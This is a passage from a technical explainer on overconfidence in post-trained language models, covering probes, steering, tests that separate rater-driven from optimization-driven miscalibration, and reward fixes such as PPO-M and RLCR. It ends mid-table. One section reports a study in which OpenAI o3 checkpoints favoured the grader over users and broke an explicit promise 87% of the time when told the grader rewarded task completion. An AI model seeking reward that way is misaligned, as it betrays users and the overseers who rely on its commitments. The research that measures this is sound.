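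The confidence in this result comes from a different model, so it doesn't show that the post-trained model retained anything. The second method is more relevant because it uses the post-trained model's final-layer activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A linear formula converts them into an approximation of the base model's activations, and the base model's output layer then calculates token probabilities. Tan, Yang and colleagues fitted the formula on up to 10,000 questions without using the correct answers. After fitting, the method needs only the post-trained model's activations and the base model's output layer. Its average ECE was 0.19.

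The Brier scores help show whether the model's own token probabilities had lost information. All the rows below cover the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so if two rows are about equally well calibrated, the confidence estimates in the row with the lower Brier score are better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Source of confidence | Trivia, ECE | Trivia, Brier score | MMLU, ECE | MMLU, Brier score |
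|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token probabilities | 0.173 | 0.209 | 0.107 | 0.215 |
| Own token probabilities, temperature fitted to known answers | 0.023 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Converted activations | 0.039 | 0.185 | 0.034 | 0.150 |
| Base model's token probabilities | 0.031 | 0.172 | 0.038 | 0.147 |

On trivia, the rescaled token probabilities were as informative as the base model's, so post-training had mostly stretched them. On MMLU, rescaling fixed the calibration, but the Brier score stayed much higher than the base model's because the token probabilities were missing some information. The converted activations recovered nearly all of it. The size of the gap in Brier score is uncertain, because a different way of choosing the temperature gave a score of 0.180.

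Some of the recovered information may have come from the base model. The conversion formula has about 17 million parameters, fitted to imitate the base model. It could have learned, for example, that the base model has low confidence on obscure topics, and applied this whenever the activations indicated such a topic. The formula worked about as well on sets of questions it hadn't been fitted to, so it didn't just memorize the training questions, but it could still have learned general patterns like this one.

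The method also worked after every stage of post-training in OLMo 2 7B. On trivia, the ECE of the model's own token probabilities rose from 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. The confidence converted from its activations had an ECE of 0.058, 0.027 and 0.031 after the same three stages, so later training did not make better estimates harder to recover.

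However, the base model is an imperfect reference. On the study's three other question sets, its probabilities for the post-trained models' answers had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.32.

### What can probes show?

A probe is a simple formula, usually linear, that predicts something from a network's activations. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, fitted probes to tell true statements from false ones on topics such as which country a city is in. Probes fitted to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B classified between 81% and 99% of statements correctly when applied to the chat version's activations. Their accuracy was within four percentage points of that of probes fitted to the chat version itself.

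Post-training had therefore left the model's representation of simple truths largely intact. This doesn't show that the model kept a good estimate of uncertainty, because a model could separate obvious truths from obvious falsehoods and yet no longer distinguish an answer with a 60% chance of being right from one with a 90% chance.

Du and colleagues also looked for the part of the network that changes confidence. They examined "entropy neurons", units in the last layer that raise or lower a model's confidence without changing which token it favors, much like a temperature setting. They found largely the same entropy neurons in the base and chat versions, with similar weights, and concluded that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. But they compared only the weights, so post-training could still make the same neurons more or less active.

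Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes to study calibration more directly. They asked models each question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. A probe then predicted that share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, this probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy between new questions. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state and explained up to 85% of the variation in that confidence.

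The two probes relied on almost completely unrelated patterns of activity. When Miao and Ungar removed the ten patterns that best predicted accuracy, the activations still predicted stated confidence almost as well as before. They conclude that the model has the information needed to state its confidence accurately but fails to use it.

A probe that successfully predicts accuracy from a model's activations doesn't establish that the model keeps a better estimate than the one it reports, because the probe is trained with an answer key that the model doesn't have. Suppose questions about minor medieval battles are hard for every model. The activations represent the topic of the question, so a probe can learn from the answer key to predict low accuracy on that topic, even if the model never estimates its chance of being right.

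An experiment by Kadavath and colleagues suggests that general question difficulty accounts for much of what such predictors learn. They trained two models of similar ability, with different pretraining data, to predict which questions they could answer. Each model was only slightly better at predicting its own success than the other model's. Liu found that the length of a solution to a grade-school math problem predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.72 for the spread of the token probabilities, so a probe that detected only length would have appeared to detect self-knowledge.

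### What can steering show?

Steering tests whether an internal pattern affects what a model writes. The researcher adds the pattern to the network's activations as the model writes and observes how the text changes. Miao and Ungar found a pattern for stated confidence by giving base models the same questions with 11 different prompts. Some prompts told the model to assume it was probably wrong, and others encouraged it to trust its reasoning. The pattern was the average difference in activations between cases where the model stated more than 75% confidence and those where it stated less than 25%.

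They then added the base models' patterns to the activations of the corresponding chat models, or subtracted them. The table shows the average stated confidence:

| Chat model | Pattern subtracted | No steering | Pattern added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39% | 88% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 88% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 63% | 90% |

Post-training thus preserved a mechanism that controls the confidence a model states. Miao and Ungar suggest that chat models may be overconfident because they fail to read out a confidence signal they still have. The experiment can't show this, because it transferred the pattern for stated confidence and not the probe for accuracy. The pattern came from prompts that told the model how confident to be, so it may represent an instruction to sound cautious or bold rather than the model's estimate of whether its answer is correct.

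Miao and Ungar also combined the two tools, using a probe to estimate the chance of a right answer to each math question and steering to move the stated confidence to that level. The ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral 7B and from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B. These seem to have been the base models, so the result is weak evidence about what post-training preserves. The improvement also comes from the probe, so printing its estimate next to the answer would have worked about as well without changing the model.

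A more informative test would change only the activity that the accuracy probe reads and check whether the model's stated confidence changes with it. If it did, the model would be using that information at least to some extent, though this wouldn't establish what the model "believes". If stated confidence stayed the same, the information could still be present without affecting the report.

### Whose answer is it?

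The ownership experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues needs no access to the model's internals. It compares a model's confidence in an answer when it appears as the model's own reply and when it appears in the user's message. Averaged across six chat models on MMLU, confidence was higher in the first case by about 16 percentage points using P(True), 18 using a stated percentage and 27 using a verbal scale. For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 8, 11 and 22 points, respectively.

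The question and the answer are the same, so at least one of the two confidences must be a poor estimate, but we can't tell from this which is closer to the best estimate the model could give. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that models are overconfident in their own answers, and they recommend presenting every answer as the user's. Doing so lowered the ECE by 10, 18 and 26 points on the three measures.

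That improvement may not mean that the models judged the answers any better. The researchers presented all four options in turn, so only a quarter of the answers were right, and the models' confidence was far too high on average. Anything that lowered it would have improved the ECE. The Brier score improved too, by 0.195 for stated percentages, but a uniform reduction in confidence would explain nearly all of that. If every confidence is too high by the same amount, the miscalibration adds the square of the ECE to the Brier score, so the reported changes in ECE imply an improvement of about 0.19. For the other two measures, the same calculation explains about three quarters of the improvement, and some of the rest could reflect better discrimination.

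Presenting all four options also means that most of the "own" answers were ones the model would not have chosen. In ordinary use, a model's choice of an answer is evidence that the answer is right. These models chose the right option about 73% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. Giving extra weight to an apparent earlier choice therefore usually works, but the experiment made it misleading. This can't be the full explanation, because the gap also appeared on tasks without listed options, at 10 to 20 points on grade-school math and 8 to 20 on an open-ended version of MMLU.

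The gap could also come from how models treat users' claims. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reject sycophancy as the main cause, since it would make a model more confident in the user's answer, not less. But a user who offers an answer and asks how likely it is to be right may seem unsure of it. If training included many conversations in which people asked about their mistakes, a model could have learned to give such answers lower confidence. The stated-percentage prompt also differed slightly in wording, asking about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

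A third version of the prompt could help separate these explanations by attributing the answer to someone other than the model or the user, such as an unnamed student taking an exam. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to an answer presented as its own and 60% to the same answer from a user. If it also assigns 60% to the student's answer, it is probably inflating its confidence in its own answers. If it assigns 80% to the student's answer, it is more likely discounting what users say.

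## Which tests tell the causes apart?

No single test identifies the cause of a model's miscalibration, but a sequence of tests can narrow down the possible causes. The easiest tests are a sensible place to start, and they involve checking the measurements, comparing versions of the model and rephrasing the questions. Later tests involve changing the stakes or retraining the model. Retraining is the most direct way to test whether rewarding confidence caused the miscalibration, but it can't show why raters favored confidence.

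The table shows what the simplest version of each of the six causes predicts for a model that reports 80% when the true chance is 70%. Rater taste and rater misjudgment share a column because both lead to the same reward in training, so tests of the finished model can't separate them. Researchers have to return to the raters and give them an answer key to tell the two apart.

| Test | Rater taste or misjudgment | Concentration | Damaged estimate | Format effect | Measurement artifact |
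|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reading, rechecked grades | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap stays if the prompt does | Gap shrinks |
| Versions before and after a stage, same prompt | Gap appears with preference training | Gap appears with any reward training, AUROC steady | AUROC may fall at any stage | Gap mostly disappears | Often a similar gap in both |
| Several confidence signals | Mainly stated confidence too high | Mainly token probability too high | Several signals lose information | Gap varies with wording | Gap limited to one signal or grader |
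| An event and its opposite | 80% and 40% | 80% and 20% (token probabilities) | Either pattern | Varies with wording | Averages 70% and 30% if noise is neutral |
| Two claims joined by "and" | 59% | No clear prediction | 64%, or 59% if distorted as a whole | Varies with wording | Averages 49% if noise is neutral |
| Announced penalty requiring 75% confidence | Abstains | No clear prediction | Answers | Depends on how the rule is worded | No clear prediction |
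| Stronger optimization | Confident wording spreads where it is rewarded | Token probabilities sharpen | AUROC may keep falling | No steady trend | No steady trend |
| Retraining without the reward for confidence | Gap shrinks | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap stays |

### Is the gap real?

Random errors in a confidence reading can look like a bias, as in the earlier example where every answer had a 0.7 chance of being correct but randomly received a confidence of 0.6 or 0.8. To check for this, researchers can sort the answers into bins by one reading and then average a second, independent reading within each bin. In the example, the second reading averages 0.7 in both bins, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy disappear. If the model consistently reported 0.8 for the answers in the upper bin, the second reading would also be 0.8 and the gap would remain.

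Repeating the question may not give an independent reading, because a model set to choose its most probable token each time will return the same number. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) instead asked some of the questions in three wordings. The study compared the probability that a model gave an event directly with the probability implied by its separate answers about the possible explanations. For example, the chance that a news report is true should match the figure calculated from the chance that its source is careful, the chance that a report from a careful source is true, and the chance that a report from a careless source is true.

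Even in a perfectly consistent model, noise keeps the average gap between the two probabilities across three wordings from being zero. If the gap varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.6, an average of three will typically be off by 0.6/√3, or about 0.35. Potash subtracted this contribution to estimate the inconsistency that persists across wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds, or about 6 percentage points near 50%. After the correction, the persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, whose true value could be zero. Averaging several answers would probably help GLM more, although the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap.

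Averaging can't remove an error that all the wordings share, and noise can cause such an error. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' repeated judgments of an event varied most when their average was in the middle of the scale, as people's do. One of the two explanations it examined is Costello and Watts's "probability theory plus noise", in which people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases and misread each case with some probability d. Their average estimate of a true probability p is then (1 − 2d)p + d. With d = 0.1, a true chance of 90% becomes 82% and a chance of 10% becomes 18%. Such noise would make a model underconfident in its preferred answers, so it explains overconfidence poorly.

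Small bins are another source of false alarms. If the true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy in a bin of 100 answers is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. About one such bin in twenty will show an accuracy below 61% or above 79% by chance. The difference between two independent bins of this size has a standard error of 6.5 points, so a five-point change after training would mean little. Reducing the error for a single bin to two points takes about 525 answers.

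ECE needs a similar check, because chance alone makes it positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. Researchers can treat the model's confidences as the true probabilities, simulate right and wrong answers from them many times, and calculate the ECE each time. If the real ECE is no higher than most of the simulated ones, the data provide little evidence of miscalibration.

Grading errors can also create a gap. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared automatic graders with carefully reviewed labels on 240 random replies. A language model agreed with the labels on 97.1% of the replies, but a simple program that looked for listed answers and stock phrases agreed on only 83.8%. Two of the study's main conclusions depended on the choice of grader. A program that misses correct answers in unexpected wording makes a model look overconfident, and this error could grow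 if post-training makes answers longer.

### Same questions, different versions and signals

If the gap remains after these checks, the next step is to find the training stage at which it appears by giving every version of the model the same questions and prompt. Moon tested OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at release. On 500 multiple-choice questions, overconfidence rose in all four families between fine-tuning and preference training, by an average of 9.3 points, while average accuracy fell by only half a point.

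The models ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well after preference training as before, with AUROC changing by at most 0.016. Calibration error was also about the same before and after, once Moon had fitted a temperature to each version. Concentration predicts both results, whereas a damaged estimate would probably have lowered AUROC or left errors that a single temperature couldn't correct. The rise was also 9.3 points on questions where the option letters held at least half of the probability in both versions, so a drift away from the answer format doesn't explain it.

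Comparing checkpoints doesn't show which feature of a training stage caused the change, because preference training changes the data, the objective and the style of the answers at once. The four model families' preference data also come from essentially two sources, with average rises of 7.8 and 9.7 points, so they aren't four independent confirmations.

Comparing several signals from one checkpoint can narrow the possible causes further. A reward for confident wording should mainly raise stated confidence, while concentration should mainly raise token probabilities. If confidence in an answer changes when the researcher attributes that answer to the user, as in the ownership experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, at least part of the gap comes from the format. These predictions are only tendencies, because a change in one signal can also affect another.

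Asking a model about both an event and its opposite shows whether it inflates every claim. A model that adds ten points to everything gives 80% to an event with a 70% chance and 40% to its opposite, for a total of 120%. A model that is too sure of the event gives 80% and 20%, which total 100%. Cho and Koshiyama used such pairs to measure the direction of a bias without knowing the outcomes. But passing the test is weak evidence of calibration. Potash's models nearly always gave totals close to 100%, yet several were inconsistent on harder questions.

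### The counterpart of the exotic-bet test

Snowberg and Wolfers separated two explanations of betting odds by looking at bets on combinations of horses as well as on single horses. Researchers can do the same with language models by using compound claims as well as single claims. Suppose the first of two claims has a 70% chance of being true, and the second has a 70% chance if the first is true. The chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Suppose also that two models each state 80% for either claim alone.

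The first model estimates the chances correctly but has learned to add 0.1 to its final report, because training rewarded higher numbers. It reports 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.59 for the compound claim. The second model had no such reward, but it overestimates the chance of each component by 0.1. Both models therefore report 0.8 for each component alone, but if the second multiplies its estimates, it reports 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the compound claim.

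In general, if the components have chances p and q and the upward shift is d, the two predictions differ by

(p + d)(q + d) − (pq + d) = d(p + q + d − 1).

The choice of claims therefore matters:

| True chance of each component | Bonus of 0.1 on the final report | Each component 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 82% | 90% |
| 70% | 59% | 64% |
| 45% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 19% | 16% |

The test works best with likely components and can't work when each has a 45% chance. A third component helps. With three claims at 70% each, the bonus predicts 44% and distorted components predict 51%. Snowberg and Wolfers likewise got their clearest result from trifectas, which are bets that combine three horses.

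A result of 59% counts against distorted components multiplied together, but it doesn't prove that there was a bonus. The model might instead estimate the compound claim as a whole and distort that estimate by 0.1, turning 0.49 into 0.59, as the bonus does. For the same reason, Snowberg and Wolfers could not distinguish a taste for risk from misjudgment of an exacta's overall chance.

Whether the compound test can separate the explanations also depends on the shape of the distortion. Snowberg and Wolfers note that judging a gamble by its parts or as a whole makes no difference if people distort probabilities by raising them to a fixed power. With a power of about 0.63, a chance of 0.7 becomes 0.8, so two such chances multiply to 0.64, which is also the result of distorting their true product, 0.49, directly. Researchers should therefore first measure the model's stated confidence in single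 claims that are true 49% of the time. The compound test can reject one of the explanations if that confidence is 59%, but not if it is 64%, because both then predict the same answer.

A model could also reach 64% despite a bonus, by writing 80% for each component and multiplying the two inflated numbers. Asking about the components and the compound claim in separate conversations, without written reasoning, reduces this risk. The test must also use the model's stated confidence, because the token probabilities of a two-part answer multiply automatically.

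*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) applied the product rule to questions that require two facts. For a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, stated confidence differed from the product by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.26 for a measure based on agreement among 16 repeated answers. But the model stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time, so it passed mostly because the product of two numbers near 1 is also near 1. Testing a model with such high stated confidence requires harder questions or another signal.

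Matta and colleagues stress that a violation could come from inconsistent beliefs or from a signal that doesn't reflect those beliefs. Chance also contributes, since a share based on 16 answers has a standard error of about 11 percentage points when the true share is 70%. Matta and colleagues reported the size of each deviation but not its direction, and the test described here would need the direction.

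Potash did report the direction of the inconsistency, including for claims that are true only if all their parts are. A direct answer of 59% is 0.21 lower in log-odds than the 64% implied by the components. For one version of these claims, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers averaged 0.32 lower than its components implied, which fits a bonus or a distortion of the whole. Claude Haiku 5.5's were 0.22 higher for another version, which would fit those explanations only if the parts were mostly unlikely. In most models with persistent inconsistency, the inconsistency varied from question to question much more than it leaned in one direction, so a uniform shift seems too simple a description. Potash didn't test earlier versions of the models, so the results don't show whether post-training was responsible.

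### Does the model respond to a different penalty?

If a model's internal estimate is more accurate than the confidence it states, the difference might show up in its decisions. Under the earlier scoring rule, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering is worthwhile only above a 75% chance of being right. A model with an accurate estimate of 70% should abstain even if it has learned to state 80%, because answering would lose an average of 0.2 points. If the model's internal estimate is also 80%, it should answer, because by that estimate answering would gain an average of 0.2 points.

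Many models hardly respond to such rules. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points and found that neither the models' abstention rates nor their stated confidence changed much. With a penalty of 10 points, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 91%. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but it still answered most of them. When the researchers instead used its stated confidence and the correct threshold to decide whether it should answer, most of its losses disappeared.

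Training may have rewarded confidence even if the model's confidence doesn't change under the announced rule, because a habit learned in training can outlast the reward. The test is informative about the model's estimate only if the model applies that rule.

Moon found that the wording of the prompt could affect abstention far more than the threshold. Telling models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, although a higher threshold shouldn't lower abstention at all. Without the instruction, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points. A researcher who tested only one threshold could easily have mistaken the effect of the prompt's wording for a careful response to risk.

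In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right and asked them to either give the answer or abstain. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly. Bad decisions therefore don't necessarily come from a bad estimate, since a model may fail to apply the rule even when it has the probability.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results with multiple-choice questions. The researchers told models to rate their confidence silently and abstain, by choosing a fifth option, if it was below a given threshold. GPT-4o and three other models abstained more as the threshold rose, and confidence measured beforehand helped predict which questions they would skip. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also changed internal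 activity associated with confidence. Abstention ranged from 66.5% when they suppressed confidence to 7.0% when they boosted it.

But Gemma's response to the thresholds depended heavily on the prompt. With the original wording, it abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Their study shows that models can use confidence to make decisions, but not that they will do so under every reasonable wording.

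A useful control is to supply the probability and check that the model follows the threshold before testing its own estimates. Passing this control isn't enough to validate the test, however. Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 did much better than Moon's main models when they were given the probability, but when they judged their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only about three points.

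### Changing what the model has learned about its grader

Models may ignore a rule in a prompt or recognize it as a test, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used fine-tuning to change what models had learned about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automated grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If each copy adopts the style it has learned the grader prefers, the model is following the grader over the users.

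The test works only if the documents describe conflicting preferences for the two parties. In early experiments, the documents described only one party's preference, and models assumed that the others agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style after reading that European law required it, because the model inferred that the leadership would support the law.

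Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. In another test, the documents described a conflict between the grader and the leadership over honesty. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

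They didn't measure calibration, but the same design could be used to do so. One copy of the model would learn that graders reward confident answers while users want to hear about doubts, and the other would learn the reverse. If each copy expressed as much confidence as it had learned graders reward, the model's overconfidence would depend at least partly on what it had learned about rewards. If both copies were equally overconfident, a fixed habit would be a better explanation, though that habit could still have come from the raters.

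A negative result would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues warn that it might only mean that the documents failed to change the model's beliefs or that the model didn't recall them during the task. The fine-tuning could also affect confidence in other ways, so researchers should compare the two copies with each other rather than with the original model. In the promise experiment, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before.

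### Varying the optimization and the reward

Developers can also strengthen the optimization and see which signals change. Under concentration, the log-odds of the favored answer rise linearly with β, even if the reward is accurate, and the ranking of answers stays the same. If the reward model favors confidence, confident wording should become more common on prompts where confident wording scores higher and rarer where hedged wording scores higher. A falling AUROC would suggest that stronger optimization is damaging the estimate, or at least the signal being measured.

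Another version of this test takes less compute because it needs no retraining. The model writes N answers to a question, and the reward model selects the best one. Shapira and colleagues show that a larger N has much the same effect on behavior as a larger β. Suppose half of a model's answers contain hedges and the reward model always scores plain answers higher. The selected answer is plain 75% of the time with two candidates and 94% with four. If the reward doesn't depend on wording or anything related to it, the share stays at 50%. This method can show which kinds of answers the reward model scores higher, but it can't test for concentration in token probabilities because the model's weights don't change.

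Comparing earlier and later checkpoints from one training run is a rougher substitute for varying β, because accuracy, answer length and the mix of training tasks may change along with the amount of optimization.

The most direct test of the raters' influence is to retrain with only the reward for confidence changed. Two sets of runs would start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, β and random seeds. In one set, developers would subtract a penalty λ from the reward for confident wording. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops a yes-or-no behavior from becoming more common on a given prompt:

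λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative.

As before, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) for answers that show the behavior, and m₀ is the average for the others. If confident wording always earns one extra point, the penalty λ is 1. When scores vary, a penalty can be needed even if confident answers score lower on average. In the earlier example of this, where a few confident answers scored very high, λ must be 0.86 at β = 2.

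Shapira and colleagues derived this formula for sycophancy but didn't train a model with it. Applied to confidence, it would keep confident wording at its starting level, which could make the model underconfident if its accuracy improved. The reward model might also reward signs of confidence that the penalty misses, such as an authoritative tone. If the gap remained after retraining, researchers would need to check for these before ruling out the reward as the cause.

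A fall in stated confidence would show that the reward mattered, but not whether raters preferred a confident tone or mistook confident wrong answers for correct ones. Another run could use judgments from raters who have an answer key, which should remove only the rewards that came from those mistakes.

### An invented case

This case and its numbers are invented. A developer gives 2,000 factual questions to a chat model that has just been through preference training. The model's stated confidence averages 84%, but 1,320 of its answers, or 66%, are correct according to the answer key, an apparent gap of 18 points. Before preference training, the model's stated confidence averaged 71%.

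The developer first checks 170 of the 680 answers marked wrong and finds that 20 are right. At that rate, about 80 of the 680 are right, so the true accuracy is close to 70%. A similar check gives 70% for the earlier version. Measuring confidence again with reworded questions gives nearly the same results, so noise isn't the main problem. Correcting the grades reduces the gap to 14 points.

With the plain prompt used for the earlier version, the new version's stated confidence is 81%, so the chat template accounts for 3 points. The AUROC of stated confidence is 0.74 in both versions, which is evidence against a large loss of information. Average token probability has risen from 71% to 80%, and a single temperature corrects it.

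The model states 81% for single claims that are true 70% of the time and 60% for those that are true 49% of the time. If it distorted the probability of each component, it would state 0.81 × 0.81, or 66%, for a compound of two claims with a 70% chance each. It states 61%, with a standard error of one point, which is close to the 60% for single claims with the same 49% chance of being true. This favors a bonus on the final report or a distortion of the whole claim's probability. Announcing a penalty doesn't help separate these two explanations, because the model doesn't follow the threshold even when the prompt supplies the probability.

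The developer then repeats preference training from the earlier version, using three random seeds for each reward. Stated confidence averages 81% with the original reward (range 80% to 82%) and 74% when the reward for confident wording is removed (range 73% to 75%). Token probabilities average 80% in both sets of runs. The reward for confident wording therefore accounts for 7 of the 10 points that preference training added to stated confidence.

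| Source of the apparent gap | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Right answers marked wrong | 4 |
| Chat template | 3 |
| Reward for confident wording | 7 |
| Other effects of preference training | 3 |
| Gap already present before preference training | 1 |

Finally, the developer shows raters 1,000 pairs of answers that differ only in a hedge. The answer is right in half of the pairs and wrong in the rest. Raters choose the unhedged version 62% of the time without an answer key and 53% of the time with one, with a standard error of 1.6 points on the second figure. Most of their preference therefore came from misjudgment, and the remainder is too small to establish that they prefer confidence itself. The developer concludes that rater misjudgment was the largest cause of the inflated stated confidence, and that concentration is the most likely cause of the inflated token probabilities.

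## Which repairs work, and what do they reveal about the cause?

Researchers have reduced miscalibration by changing the reward, training the model further, and rescaling its confidence afterward. Most of these repairs work best on questions like those used to fit them. Some produce confidence that matches accuracy on average but is little help in deciding which answers to trust. Changing the reward provides the best evidence about the cause, provided nothing else changes.

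Rescaling can correct a distortion regardless of its cause. Of the two models that reported 80% when the true chance was 70%, one did so because of a bonus for high numbers and the other because of a distorted estimate. A table that changes 80% to 70% repairs both, so its success doesn't show which cause was responsible. Developers can test the reward's effect by training two copies of a model with rewards that differ only in how they treat confidence. Any consistent difference between the copies must come from that part of the reward.

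### Correcting the reward model

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested two changes to RLHF, both aimed at reward models that favor high stated confidence on good and bad answers alike. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. The researchers took pairs of chosen and rejected answers and made two versions of each answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. They then minimized the average of

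−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)).

Here R is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the Bradley-Terry probability that raters prefer an answer that scores z higher than the other. The loss is low when high confidence raises the score of a chosen answer and lowers the score of a rejected one.

Before this retraining, one reward model gave a higher score to the high-confidence version of 97% of chosen answers and 94% of rejected ones. Afterward, the figures were 64% and 38%. The model no longer tended to score bad answers higher when they were confident, but the effect of confidence on its scores still depended only loosely on answer quality.

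The second method, PPO-C, keeps the original reward model and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence s (from 0 to 1) from the answer, scores the rest as r̂, and uses the reward

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5),

where Δ is a running average of recent scores. Suppose Δ is 1. An answer that scores 3 earns 4.6 with a stated confidence of 90% and 1.4 with 10%. For an answer that scores −1, the rewards are −2.6 and 0.6.

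Both methods need training prompts that ask for a confidence, which ordinary PPO lacked. The researchers therefore also ran PPO with these prompts and the original reward model. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with step-by-step reasoning:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 54.8% | 0.437 | 0.514 |
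| Ordinary PPO | 73.9% | 0.257 | 0.523 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, original reward model | 74.3% | 0.255 | 0.504 |
| PPO-M | 77.0% | 0.191 | 0.550 |
| PPO-C | 76.4% | 0.155 | 0.558 |

Compared with the control in the third row, PPO-M lowered the ECE by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. The higher accuracy explains part of the lower ECE. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average stated confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, so it fell by only 3.7 points, from 99.8% for the control to 96.1% for PPO-M.

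PPO-M had a lower ECE than the control in all 24 comparisons, which covered two models, two prompting methods and six question sets. This is good causal evidence that the way a reward model treats stated confidence affects the confidence a language model learns to state.

It is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where prompts rarely ask for a number. The paper describes ordinary PPO as harming calibration, but the PPO model's ECE was higher than the fine-tuned starting model's in only 11 of 24 comparisons. Rising accuracy probably hid some of the harm to calibration.

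Neither method rewards an honest probability. PPO-C's reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best report is 100% for an answer likely to score above average and 0% for one likely to score below it. PPO-M's loss likewise uses only "high" and "low", with no target such as 70%. This may be why AUROC stayed below 0.70 for both methods in every comparison.

A version of PPO-M for DPO lowered the average ECE with step-by-step reasoning from 0.33 to 0.18 in a Mistral 7B model that had already been through DPO. In a control run, further training with ordinary DPO on the same answer pairs, without the confidence terms, lowered it to 0.24. More than half of the improvement therefore did not come from correcting the reward for confidence.

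### Rewarding honest probabilities

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined a proper scoring rule with a reward for correctness. Their method, RLCR, gives an answer with stated confidence q the reward

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The model's average score is highest when its reported confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is right. That score is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If it reports its confidence honestly, an answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average, and one with a 30% chance scores 0.09.

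The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic score has this problem even with the correctness reward added. If the best available answer has a 50% chance of being right, reporting that confidence honestly earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% earns zero. Damani and colleagues prove that the approach works for scoring rules whose penalties have an upper limit, if the reward for correctness is large enough.

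*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) connects this reward to decisions about when to answer. Suppose a system gives the model's answer only if its stated confidence is at least t. It earns 1 − t for a right answer, loses t for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. Adding up these scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

∫₀^q (y − t) dt = qy − q²/2,

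which is exactly half the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains the model for cautious and daring users at once.

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the needed paragraphs so that many questions had no certain answer. They compared RLCR with training on correctness alone and also tested both models on six other sets of questions:

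| Version | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
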